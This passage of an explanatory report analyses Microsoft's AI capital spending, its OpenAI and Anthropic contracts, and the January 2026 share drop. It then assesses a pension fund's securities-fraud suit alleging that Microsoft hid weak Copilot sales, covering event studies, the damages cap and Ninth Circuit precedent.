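A stricter measure of free cash flow would subtract all capital spending, including leases, from the $183 billion in cash that operations generated in the year to June 2026. That would leave about $38 billion, compared with the $67 billion Microsoft reported. For the December quarter alone, it would show a shortfall of $1.7 billion.

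Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in the same year through dividends and buybacks. Its reported free cash flow comfortably covered this, but the stricter figure would not have. The company is not short of money, and Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027. Still, the expansion now uses most of the cash the business generates.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

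On 28 October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, and Nadella said the value of its investment had grown roughly tenfold, according to Microsoft's transcript. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new computing power OpenAI needed, according to CIO Dive.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Until then, each had paid the other a share of some of its revenue. Hood said that Microsoft's payments would end, while OpenAI's would continue through 2030. In October, Nadella had said the revenue sharing would last "until AGI or through 2030". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work as well as people can. Hood now praised the predictability of OpenAI's payments, which suggests that reaching AGI would no longer end them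 early.

Nadella said Microsoft could also use OpenAI's most advanced models until 2032 without paying royalties. This should improve the return on Microsoft's chips when they run those models in Copilot.

Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, published in October 2026, gives a larger sum. According to Herrera, Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages almost $7 billion a year.

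These commitments help explain why Microsoft's contracted backlog grew from $392 billion in September 2025 to $677 billion a year later. The first figure predates OpenAI's $250 billion order.

OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog in December 2025, or about $281 billion, the latest known figure. Its share has probably fallen since, because customers other than the leading AI developers accounted for all the growth in the June 2026 quarter, according to Microsoft's transcript. If OpenAI still owed $281 billion in September 2026, its share would have been about 42%. Anthropic's minimum commitment would add 7 percentage points if Microsoft counted all of it in the backlog, bringing the two companies' combined share to nearly half.

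When Jefferies analyst Brent Thill asked about this dependence in January, Hood said she would have looked at the other 55% of the backlog. That portion was roughly $350 billion, had grown 28% in a year, and was spread across many products, industries and countries. She said it was also larger than most competitors' entire backlogs.

Microsoft depends on AI developers much less for its current revenue. In July Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading AI developers. But that total includes a lot of office software, which makes the developers' share look small. They accounted for the remaining revenue, which was more than $21 billion. If nearly all of that was for Azure, they provided about a fifth of Azure's revenue.

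Stifel estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth in the year to June 2026, The Next Web reported. That would put the increase in Azure's revenue from OpenAI at about $14.5 billion.

### Following the money

Critics call some AI deals circular because a supplier gives a customer money that comes back as sales. The Anthropic agreement shows how this could work. Suppose Microsoft invests the full $5 billion, Anthropic spends all of it on Azure, and the computing costs Microsoft $3 billion to provide:

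1. Microsoft pays Anthropic $5 billion and receives shares. It records no expense, because it has exchanged one asset for another.
2. Anthropic pays the $5 billion back to Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft records $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit.
3. Microsoft has its cash back, apart from the $3 billion it spent on the computing, and it still owns the shares.

Azure's revenue has grown by $5 billion without any money from outside customers. Microsoft has in effect bought the shares with $3 billion of computing power.

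If other investors value Anthropic more highly, Microsoft can record a further profit on its Anthropic shares. In the June 2026 quarter, it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on this investment. Such gains do not count towards Azure's revenue or Microsoft's operating profit, but they affect net income. Xinhua reported that net income rose 32% in the September 2026 quarter, but only 18% excluding Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, which went from a $3.09 billion loss a year earlier to a small gain.

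The circular part of the Anthropic deal is fairly small, however. Microsoft's $5 billion investment could pay for at most a sixth of the original $30 billion commitment, or a ninth of the $44.9 billion in the prospectus. Anthropic has to get the rest from its own customers or other investors.

Microsoft's defenders can also give a strong answer to any suggestion that the sales are fake. The AI developers run their models on the machines covered by these contracts, and Azure has been so short of capacity that it could probably have rented many of those machines to someone else.

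It is less reassuring about whether the sales will last. An AI developer can use every chip it rents and still be paying with its investors' money, so the return ultimately depends on what people and businesses will pay for AI. In April, Weiss asked "who's paying for all this". His surveys found companies eager to buy from Microsoft, but their technology budgets were not growing faster overall, and neither was the economy.

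Nadella answered that businesses would pay for AI agents that lowered the cost of a task or raised revenue, and that some of the money would come from outside their technology budgets. In July he told CNN that AI would have to raise economic output or the boom would end badly, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay

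Microsoft would first have to remove the lost contracts from its backlog. This would not cost it cash by itself, because the backlog is revenue it has yet to earn. The effect on Azure's profit would depend on who else wanted the machines.

Suppose a developer pays Azure $10 billion a year. Depreciation on the machines it uses is $5 billion, and electricity and other running costs are $2 billion, which leaves Microsoft a profit of $3 billion. If the developer failed during a shortage like the one in 2026, Microsoft might lose a few months' revenue, but it could rent the machines to waiting customers or use them for Copilot.

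But an AI developer is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and then other customers would need less capacity too. Suppose Microsoft could rent out only half the machines, at 60% of the old price. Revenue would fall to $3 billion. Switching off the other half might cut running costs to $1 billion, but depreciation would still be $5 billion. Azure's $3 billion profit would become a $3 billion loss, and Microsoft's stake in the developer would also lose value.

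Microsoft has some protection. It could buy fewer new chips, as Hood told Moerdler in July. OpenAI rents ordinary processors as well as GPUs, and the ordinary processors would be easier to rent to other businesses. Microsoft has also turned down some large AI contracts to avoid relying on too few customers. Even so, OpenAI's $281 billion was more than two and a half times Azure's revenue for the year to June 2026.

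### The reported cost cuts

In October 2026 several outlets reported that Azure was trying to cut costs by 20%, based on The Information's *Microsoft Cloud President Asks Leaders to Find 20% Cost Cuts*. That article, which cited a person with direct knowledge of the matter, said Microsoft had discussed significant cuts and that Girish Bablani, Azure's president, had asked senior leaders in his group of about 11,500 employees for proposals.

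A Microsoft spokesperson said that "Azure leadership has not directed teams to develop cost-cutting plans", but added that every responsible company prepares for a range of scenarios, according to Ehsan. Savings from such plans would reportedly have helped pay for data centres and for higher salaries to keep engineers whom rivals such as Anthropic were trying to hire.

Bablani's group builds the software that runs Microsoft's cloud servers, and its budget is not the same as the cost of the data centres. Ehsan therefore probably went too far in treating the target as a 20% cut to Azure's "cost base" and wondering whether growth was costing more than it appeared to. If the group costs $400,000 per employee, its budget is $4.6 billion and a 20% cut would save about $0.9 billion, or roughly two days of Microsoft's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

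The evidence that Microsoft is trying to save on staff is firmer. Its workforce shrank by 2% in the year to June 2026, and in late October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, or 27% of the total, according to Herrera. He linked the offer to the company's shift towards AI, which had put it under pressure to cut costs. A company can offer buyouts while its AI business is profitable, so the offer shows that the expansion is expensive but not that it is failing.

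### What Azure earns

Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit, but its old reporting segments give a rough range for the June 2026 quarter. The segment that contained Azure had $39.3 billion of revenue and an operating profit of about $16.1 billion, a margin of 41%. Azure accounted for $29.4 billion of the revenue, and the other $9.9 billion came mainly from server software.

Even if that other business had no costs, it could have contributed only $9.9 billion of the profit, so Azure must have earned at least $6.2 billion, an operating margin of 21%. Its actual margin was probably higher but below the segment's 41%, because Hood said Azure's growing share of sales was lowering the segment's gross margin.

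Azure as a whole was therefore profitable, at least as Microsoft divides its costs. But most of that profit could come from ordinary storage and databases rather than AI services. To calculate the return on the AI spending, investors would need the profit from AI alone and the value of the equipment that produces it, and Microsoft publishes neither. Microsoft merged its segments in September 2026, so investors can't repeat even this rough estimate for Azure.

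## Why the shares fell

Several things could have pushed Microsoft's shares down in January 2026, including doubts about the return on AI spending. The company published its results for the December 2025 quarter after the market closed on 28 January. The shares closed 10% lower the next day, falling from $481.63 to $433.50. The cause of the fall matters because the fund has to prove that the alleged deception produced investors' losses.

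News reports said the fall wiped out $357 billion. That is the drop in price multiplied by the number of shares, which Fund Library's *Microsoft Corporation* gives as 7,425,629,076:

$48.13 × 7.426 billion ≈ $357 billion

Only Nvidia had ever lost more market value in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Such records partly reflect how big these companies have become. In percentage terms, the drop was Microsoft's seventh-worst in a day since it went public in 1986, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* (2026).

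The shares had also risen 8% in the five trading days before the results, from $444.11 on 21 January, according to daily prices from Stock Alarm, a price-tracking site. The fall therefore left them only about 2% below their price a week earlier, and part of it may have come from investors losing optimism they had just gained.

### What investors learned that evening

Microsoft earned $4.14 a share, adjusted for one-off items, more than the $3.91 analysts had expected. The table lists the less favorable news.

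| News on 28 January | What analysts had expected | Does the fund say Microsoft hid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure grew 39%, or 38% in constant currency, and Microsoft forecast 37% to 38% for the next quarter | 39% to 39.4% for the December quarter | Partly: it says Microsoft hid the diversion of chips to Copilot |
| Capital spending was $37.5 billion | $34.3 billion | Partly: it says Microsoft hid the need to spend billions more on Copilot and research |
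| Copilot had 15 million paid seats | More than that, according to the fund | Yes |
| OpenAI made up 45% of the contracted backlog | No known forecast | No |
| Microsoft forecast $12.6 billion of revenue for the segment that included Windows | $13.7 billion | No |
| Microsoft's forecasts implied a lower operating margin than expected | 45.5% | No |

In its complaint, the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System mentions Microsoft's dependence on AI developers as background. But it leaves OpenAI's share of the backlog out of both its list of facts that Microsoft allegedly hid and its account of the January news. It also leaves out the weak Windows forecast.

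The table's 39.4% is the average forecast compiled by the data service StreetAccount, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020*. It gives some support to the fund's claim that Azure missed expectations. GeekWire compared it with Azure's 38% constant-currency growth, which makes the miss look larger. If 39% is the right comparison, Azure fell short by 0.4 points, or about $70 million of revenue. Osipov, however, citing Bloomberg, wrote that analysts had expected 38%.

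A small disappointment can still move a share price a long way if it changes what investors expect for many years. One simple formula values a company at its yearly cash payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. With a required return of 8% and permanent growth of 5%, a company is worth about 33 times its payout:

1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05) ≈ 33.3

If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.67%, the stock is worth 30 times its payout, or 10% less than before. The more detailed models used to value Microsoft are also sensitive to growth forecasts in this way.

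### What analysts and reporters blamed

Most explanations at the time concerned spending, Azure or OpenAI. Gerut (2026) wrote *Microsoft demand backlog doubles to $625 billion thanks to OpenAI* on the evening of the results, when the shares were down nearly 5% in after-hours trading. She pointed to Azure's slower growth, the shortage of capacity and the rise in spending. Bloomberg also blamed record AI spending and slower cloud growth.

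By noon the next day, attention had moved towards OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained*, called capital spending the immediate trigger but said OpenAI's share of the backlog worried analysts even more. The $440 billion in her title was the loss at midday, before the shares recovered a little. GeekWire also said the OpenAI figure "seemed to concern investors most".

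Dan Ives of Wedbush, an investment firm, said investors had wanted less spending and quicker revenue from AI. He lowered his price target to $575 but called the fall a buying opportunity. Dan Romanoff of Morningstar still valued the shares at $600 each. Rick Sherlund, who had followed Microsoft since it went public, thought the market was simply in "a foul mood".

Analysts at the bank UBS came closest to the fund's case. Their conversations with customers suggested that Copilot was not the reason for the 16% growth in Microsoft's revenue from office software for businesses, and they said Microsoft needed to "prove" that its investments were good. Jason Ader of the investment firm William Blair read the Copilot news more favourably, noting that the number of customers with more than 35,000 seats had tripled in a year.

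Few people blamed the fall on the total number of paid Copilot seats, which is awkward for the fund because its strongest complaint about what investors were told is that this total was missing. Gerut discussed Copilot's use of chips without mentioning the 15 million seats, and Roytburg did not mention Copilot.

Still, these explanations were educated guesses made within hours or days of the drop. Doubts about Copilot could also have been part of the worry about spending. If Microsoft had announced 40 million paid seats that evening, investors might have been much calmer about $37.5 billion of capital spending.

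### What an event study can separate

Economists use event studies to separate company news from movements in the wider market. They look at a period before the news and estimate how the share usually moves when the market does. They use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news, then subtract the prediction from what happened. The remainder is called the abnormal return:

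abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily drift, which is usually close to zero.

On 29 January the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.13%, according to the market figures shown with *Stock Market Today, Jan. 29* (2026). Google Finance's *Microsoft Corp* gave Microsoft's beta as 1.11 in September 2026. A proper study would estimate beta from data before January, but the difference would hardly matter here. Treating alpha as zero gives:

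−9.99% − (1.11 × −0.13%) ≈ −9.85%

The wider market explains almost none of the $48.13 fall in January, leaving about $47 unexplained. An economist would compare this with the share's normal unexplained movements. If those were typically about 1.5% a day, the January fall was more than six times as large, so it is very unlikely to have been due to chance.

The effect of the wider fall in software shares is harder to estimate. Fintool, a financial research company, reported that software shares had their worst day since April 2025. If, for example, they fell 4% and Microsoft usually moves in line with them, subtracting their fall would leave an abnormal return of about −6%, or a drop of $29 a share instead of $47.

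That subtraction would be fair if investors were selling software companies for reasons unrelated to Microsoft's results. The CNBC commentator Jim Cramer, for example, described "the collapse of software and the ascent of hardware" that day. But Fintool said Microsoft's results had set off the wider decline. If so, subtracting that decline would remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

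The bigger problem for the fund is that an event study produces one number for the day, and Microsoft released all its news in one evening. More than four fifths of the fall had happened by the time regular trading opened at $439.99. Experts can examine after-hours trades minute by minute, but investors may take longer than a few minutes to understand a new figure. Experts can also study how analysts changed their forecasts, though an analyst may cut a price target for several reasons.

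Suppose an expert nevertheless divided the $47 fall in the share price into $14 for capital spending, $13 for OpenAI's share of the backlog, $12 for Azure and $8 for Copilot's seat count. If Microsoft had wrongly hidden only Copilot's weak sales, the fund could claim $8 a share. If the court also accepted that Copilot's problems caused the higher spending and Azure's slowdown, the claim could rise to $34 a share. It would still exclude the $13 for OpenAI.

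The fund's position that Microsoft's share price quickly reflected public information limits the larger claim. If so, the price should already have reflected Hood's October 2025 warning that Azure was losing revenue because of Microsoft's other priorities, and only information that was new in January could have caused the fall.

### The share price since January

The fund says the shares kept falling as more bad news about Copilot came out, dropping below $393 on 5 February and to $380 by 20 March. Those were the lowest prices on each day, and the closing prices were slightly higher.

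| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $481.63 | Last close before the results |
| 29 January | $433.50 | First close after the results |
| 5 February | $393.67 | The *Journal* had described Copilot's problems two days earlier |
| 20 March | $381.87 | Microsoft had reorganised its Copilot teams three days earlier |
| 27 March | $356.77 | Lowest close of the spring |
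| 29 May | $450.24 | The fund would sue two weeks later |
| Late June | About $352 | Low point of the summer |
| 30 July | $437.04 | Microsoft had reported faster Azure growth the evening before |
| 29 September | $508.96 | The October results were about a month away |
| 13 November | $523.88 | Azure's 48% growth was public |
| 20 November | $484.52 | AI shares were falling sharply |
| 4 December | $452.54 at midday | A report said OpenAI was missing its revenue target |

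The prices up to March come from Stock Alarm, and the May price from StatMuse. The July figure comes from Trading Economics' *Microsoft Stock Price Hits 47-week Low* (2026), and the September figure from Google Finance. The June price and both November prices come from International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy Microsoft Stock?* (2026).

The *Journal* article of 3 February is a useful comparison because it was mainly about Copilot. The shares fell $12.16 that day, or 2.9%, which suggests investors may have cared about Copilot's problems. An expert would still have to subtract any fall in other software shares. The rest of the fund's timeline fits that explanation less well. The shares fell 5% on 5 February, when the fund identifies no new article about Copilot, and only 0.1% on 17 March, when the *Journal* reported the reorganisation.

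By the autumn the shares had more than recovered. They rose after the July results, and gained about another 4% in after-hours trading in October when Microsoft reported 48% growth for Azure, according to Wheatley. The recovery fits the view that investors had been worried about growth and the return on spending. But it doesn't rule out deception as a cause of the January fall, because a company can fix a problem that it once concealed.

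Microsoft had fallen much further than the market in January, but in November it fell less than many other AI shares. On 20 November it lost 2.8%, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.3% and Nvidia lost 14%. In early trading on 25 November, Microsoft was down 3.4% and Amazon 5.6%, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Slides Over 3% As AI Rout, Tariff Threats And Inflation* (2026).

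Microsoft's shares fell 2.2% on 10 November, when Anthropic launched a spreadsheet tool that competes with Excel.

The January worry about OpenAI returned on 4 December. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). Microsoft's shares were down 3.1% at midday, which left them 4% above their 29 January close and 6% below their price before the results.

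Other companies' shares fell further that day. Oracle, which also has a large data-centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Technology shares as a group fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The reaction supports the idea that investors value Microsoft partly on OpenAI's prospects, but it doesn't show how much of the January fall came from concern about OpenAI.

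### The 90-day limit on damages

Damages in these cases depend mainly on how much the fraud inflated the share price. Cornerstone Research's *Limiting Rule 10b-5 Damages Claims* (2014) defines this inflation as the price an investor paid minus the share's true value.

A 1995 law also caps what an investor can recover at the purchase price minus the average closing price over the 90 days that begin with the corrective disclosure, the news that reveals the hidden truth. Gallagher, an insurance broker, calls this the "bounce-back rule" because a quick recovery in the price lowers the cap. Congress wanted investors to recover losses caused by the fraud, "not by other market conditions", according to Law360's *Market Rebound May Curb Securities Class Actions, Damages*.

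If the 90 days began on 29 January, they ended on 28 April. Microsoft's closing price averaged $395.02 from 29 January to 17 April. Convextrade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2026* shows that April's closing prices ranged from $369.37 to $432.92, so the 90-day average must be between about $392 and $399. The example below uses $395.

Suppose an investor bought 100 shares at $510 during the class period and still held them at the end of April. Her ceiling would be:

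($510 − $395) × 100 = $11,500

She could recover $800 if the fraud had inflated the price by $8 a share, or $4,700 if it had inflated the price by the whole $47. Both amounts are below the ceiling, so it would not reduce her recovery.

If she had paid $430 a share, the most she could recover would be $35 a share, which would reduce a $47 claim but not an $8 one. An investor who had paid less than the 90-day average would recover nothing, as the federal appeals court that covers Seattle explained in an earlier case.

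If an investor sells during the 90 days, the average runs only until the sale, according to *Damages in Securities Class Actions*. If the investor who paid $510 had sold on 5 February, the average of the six closing prices up to then would have been $417.71, and her damages would have been capped at $92.29 a share.

The pension fund paid at least $474.83 for each share it bought during the class period. If it held them through April, the ceiling on its damages would be at least about $80 a share, which would not reduce its damages even if the court attributed the entire January fall to fraud. By 13 November the shares had recovered enough for an investor who had paid $510 to sell at a profit, but this did not change the ceiling because the 90 days had ended more than six months earlier.

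## What the court must decide, and where the case stands

Nobody will need to calculate damages unless the investors first show that Microsoft committed fraud. They are suing under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, the regulation that puts it into effect. To win, they must prove six things:

1. Microsoft or its executives made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors.
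2. They did so with scienter.
3. The deception had a connection with the buying or selling of shares.
4. Investors relied on it.
5. Investors lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

The fund should be able to prove two of these easily, because it bought shares during the class period and the price then fell. Microsoft can contest the other four. The fund is also suing under section 20(a) of the same act, which makes people who control a company liable for its fraud, so that claim fails if there was no fraud.

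The first major test is a motion to dismiss, in which Microsoft asks the judge to end the case early. In ruling on it, the judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true. But the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to explain why each statement was misleading and to give specific facts that point to scienter. The law also normally blocks discovery until the judge has ruled, so the investors have to meet these requirements without Microsoft's internal documents.

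### Were the statements misleading?

Courts usually reject claims based on vague praise, or puffery, because sensible investors discount it. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026) work for WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. In *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, they concluded that judges had let suits over AI statements go forward only where investors challenged "concrete, verifiable statements" and had specific facts showing that those statements were wrong when made.

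By that standard, Hood's "best in class AI capabilities" is probably too vague. Nadella's remark that outside tests ranked Agent Mode best-in-class is specific enough, since anyone could look up the tests. But the fund doesn't allege that the tests ranked it lower, so the remark may have been true.

Investors have one recent ruling to cite against the puffery defence. In 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's business court, found that a company could be liable for falsely presenting its AI as a functioning product to attract investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). The ruling would help the investors only a little, because it came in a state-law fraud case and because Copilot was a functioning product. Their dispute with Microsoft is about how well Copilot worked and sold.

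A company can also mislead people with a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out what they need to understand it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that half-truths can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but silence alone cannot. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, and not mentioning the cake is pure silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and investors complained that Macquarie's filings had not discussed a new international shipping rule that was about to cut demand for that oil.

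The ruling weakens the fund's claim that Microsoft failed to report known trends. Even if regulations required Microsoft to discuss slow Copilot sales in its filings, the omission would not be enough for a Rule 10b-5 claim. The fund must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court did not decide whether the parts of the rule that prohibit fraudulent schemes cover silence. The fund invokes those parts too, but the scheme it describes consists of the same statements and omissions.

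The fund's claims about Copilot therefore depend on matching what the executives said with what they left out. These four statements are specific enough to test:

| Statement | Possible problem | What the investors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella, 30 July: record growth in seats | He gave no total | Evidence that investors took "record" to mean large sales, and that he knew it |
| Nadella, 30 July: strong use, judging by how many users returned each week | Recon Analytics found that subscribers were turning to rivals | Microsoft's own figures showing weak use at the time |
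| Spataro, 10 September: 70% of the Fortune 500 used Copilot "in a pretty extensive way" | Many may have bought only a few seats | Customer records showing limited use |
| Jha, 2 December: customers' own comparisons showed a growing lead over tools that used connectors | Many workers with a choice preferred rivals | Evidence that the comparisons did not show this |

Spataro's statement looks the most promising for the investors. "Pretty extensive" is vague, but it describes how customers were using Copilot at the time, and Microsoft's records could show whether it was true. Nadella's remark about weekly use is harder to challenge with the Recon survey, because the decline that Recon measured began in late July and mostly came after he spoke.

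Both sides can cite helpful decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Seattle. In *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), it said that a statement can be incomplete as long as it does not give a false impression. Microsoft can argue that a claim of "record" growth covers only growth, not the total.

The investors can answer with *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016). Arena told investors that animal studies supported its weight-loss drug, but did not tell them that regulators were worried about cancer in rats. The Ninth Circuit allowed that case to proceed because a company that promotes good news must not hide bad news that changes its meaning. But what Arena left out contradicted what it had said. Having 15 million seats does not contradict a claim of record growth, so the investors would need evidence of something worse, such as internal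 figures showing that customers had stopped using the seats they bought.

The Ninth Circuit has been more helpful to investors on risk warnings. In 2023 it ruled that Facebook may have misled investors by warning that misuse of people's data could harm its business when a political consulting firm had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dropped the case in 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still binds the Seattle court. The investors can use the ruling against Microsoft's warning that products might not work as intended if they show that Copilot had already failed in a way that mattered to the business.

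### Forecasts and facts already public

The 1995 law also protects forecasts. In the Ninth Circuit, a company is not liable for a statement if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

This should protect Jha's prediction that Copilot would become the way people manage their AI agents. Nobody could have known in December 2025 whether he was right. The fund argues that Microsoft's warnings were inadequate and that executives knew their forecasts were false, but it gives no separate evidence of what they knew about any particular forecast.

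Most of the important statements about Copilot would fall outside this protection because they described current users or past sales. Speakers cannot protect such statements by mixing them with predictions. If Jha says engagement has doubled and Copilot will beat its rivals, only the second claim is a forecast.

Microsoft can also argue that investors already knew some of what it allegedly hid. Its best example is Hood's October 2025 warning about the chip shortage. This defence works only if the company made the truth clear enough to correct any false impression, and judges often wait for more evidence before deciding whether it did. Hood was unusually direct, so her remarks may defeat the claim about diverted chips for anyone who bought shares afterwards.

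The argument is weaker for Copilot. Anyone who used the product could discover its faults, and some customers complained about them publicly. But outsiders could not see the number of paid seats or the results of Microsoft's own customer surveys.

### Did the executives intend to mislead investors?

In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court told judges to compare the guilty explanation for an executive's conduct with the innocent ones. For the case to go on, the guilty explanation must be at least as convincing as any innocent one.

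The guilty explanation is that the executives knew few customers were buying Copilot and some were losing interest, so they chose figures that hid this. The innocent explanation is that they believed in a new product with rapidly growing sales, knew it had faults and were fixing them, and did not think they had to publish the total seat count. Companies often keep sales figures from competitors. Microsoft also disclosed the seat count in January 2026, although it could have waited longer.

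Nadella almost certainly knew the total, since he could hardly have announced record growth in seats without someone at Microsoft having counted them. Under *South Ferry v. Killinger* (2008), the Ninth Circuit also allows judges to infer that senior executives knew facts so important to the business that it would be absurd to think otherwise, and Copilot was important enough to Microsoft for that rule to apply. But the fund has less evidence that Nadella also knew investors would misunderstand the company's statements without the seat count.

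Nadella's share sales add little. The Ninth Circuit considers how much an executive sold, the timing, and whether the sale fits his past behaviour. Nadella had 940,057 shares in his own name just before he sold 149,205 of them in September 2025:

149,205 ÷ 940,057 ≈ 16%

In *Metzler v. Corinthian Colleges* (2008), the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by an executive's sale of 37% of his shares, and said it usually looked for larger sales and for sales by other defendants. The fund describes no sales by Hood, Spataro or Jha. Nadella sold at around $505 a share, about 8% below the record price during the class period.

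Nadella's trading plan makes his sales even weaker evidence. Since 2023, US regulations have required executives to wait at least 90 days after adopting such a plan before selling, and he waited 180. Executives must also certify that they have no important nonpublic information. The investors could argue that his certification was false, but they would have to show what he knew about Copilot when he adopted the plan.

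Former employees could help the investors more. If a manager had given Nadella a report showing that customers were abandoning Copilot, and he had praised its usage a week later, a judge could easily infer that he meant to mislead. Lawyers can cite unnamed witnesses in a complaint, but they must explain how each one knew what happened. The *Journal* found employees willing to talk about Copilot, so the investors' lawyers may find some too.

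### Did investors rely on the statements?

Investors normally do not have to prove that they heard Nadella praise Copilot. Few of them listen to earnings calls, and it would be impractical for thousands of them to prove that they had. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors rely on a share's market price, and that the price in an efficient market reflects important public statements. If a false statement makes the price too high, it harms even buyers who never heard it.

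Microsoft's shares fit this presumption well. They trade on a large exchange, and dozens of analysts follow them. Investors traded nearly 129 million shares on 29 January 2026, according to the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System.

Microsoft could still defeat the presumption by showing that its statements had no effect on the share price. It would normally try to show this when the investors ask to sue as a class. The investors could reply that the statements kept an already high price from falling. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court said this argument is weaker when the original statement was general and the later bad news was specific. That weakens a claim that the phrase "best in class" kept the price up until Microsoft disclosed 15 million seats. The statement about record growth in seats matches that disclosure more closely.

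The fund also cites *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), which allows courts to presume reliance when a company keeps quiet about something it had a duty to disclose. The Ninth Circuit applies this presumption only to cases that are mainly about omissions, so the fund probably loses it by stressing what the executives said. But describing the case as one about silence would create a problem under *Macquarie*. The fund should not need the presumption, because *Basic* should be enough to establish reliance.

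### Did the alleged deception cause the loss?

In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot prove a loss just by showing that they paid too much for a share. An investor who buys at an inflated price and sells before the truth comes out may lose nothing, because the next buyer overpays too. Dura's shares had fallen by almost half after it announced weak drug sales. The investors said Dura had misled them about a different product, an asthma inhaler that regulators declined to approve months after the shares fell. The Court found they had not adequately connected their loss to the alleged deception.

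Microsoft can make a similar argument, since much of the bad news in January 2026 had little to do with Copilot's quality or sales. But unlike the company in *Dura*, Microsoft disclosed the missing seat count on the same evening as the other bad news.

The Ninth Circuit also takes a fairly broad view of causation. In a 2018 case against the solar company First Solar, it said investors can recover if the facts a company concealed caused their loss, even if the market did not learn of any fraud at the time. That would help the investors claim losses from the spending and Azure news as well as from the seat count, but they would have to prove that Copilot's hidden faults led to the extra spending and Azure's slowdown.

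The *Journal* article is harder to fit into the case because it appeared on 3 February, six days after the class period ended. Investors who bought during the class period and still held their shares could argue that the article caused them a further loss. But if it revealed facts that Microsoft was still hiding, anyone who bought between 29 January and 2 February also paid too much, and the suit does not cover them. The plaintiffs could extend the class period, or they could use the article mainly as evidence of what was happening inside Microsoft in 2025.

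The Melius note is weaker evidence for this part of the case, because a new opinion about public facts may not reveal anything a company had hidden.

### How courts have handled similar cases

Lawsuits about AI have become a regular part of securities litigation. They made up about 8% of securities class actions in 2025 according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026), and 10% according to *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the economic consulting firm CRA. CRA counted 87 such lawsuits from 2021 to March 2026. In 67, investors said a company had misled them about AI-driven results, demand for its AI products or its ability to sell those products. In 37, they said it had exaggerated its AI abilities, and six concerned the costs of AI. The Microsoft case combines all three kinds of claim.

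The Microsoft case is unusual mainly for its size. In CRA's cases brought only under section 10(b), the median company lost $4.9 billion in market value from its peak during the class period to the end of that period. Microsoft lost more than 70 times as much in one day. But its shares fell about 21% from their record to the close on 29 January, far less than the median loss of 52%. CRA's figures include losses from every cause, so they show how much might be in dispute but not how much investors could recover.

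Companies have won several of the early AI cases, though the results vary.

| Company sued | What investors challenged | Result or stage |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Demand for its AI features and its ability to make money from them | The court dismissed the case; final judgment came in January 2026 |
| Tempus AI | The value of its contracts and its AI abilities | The lead investor withdrew in October 2025 |
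| A New Jersey data engineering company | Its AI abilities | A judge dismissed the case by April 2026 |
| Apple | Its promises about Siri, and its compliance with a court order | Both sides have filed their arguments on dismissal |
| Oracle | Its spending on AI infrastructure | An investor sued in February 2026 |
| ZoomInfo | Its sales practices, with no claim about AI | Most of the case survived in October 2025 |

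The case against GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, is the closest match for the Copilot claims. Investors said the company had overstated demand for its AI features, and its shares fell 21% in a day after a weak forecast. A California federal court dismissed the case. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) concludes that general statements about AI features are hard to challenge when technically accurate. Microsoft will probably cite the decision because the California court also follows the Ninth Circuit. However, the decision does not bind the Seattle judge, and the investors can point to more outside evidence about Copilot, including the Recon survey and the *Journal*'s interviews.

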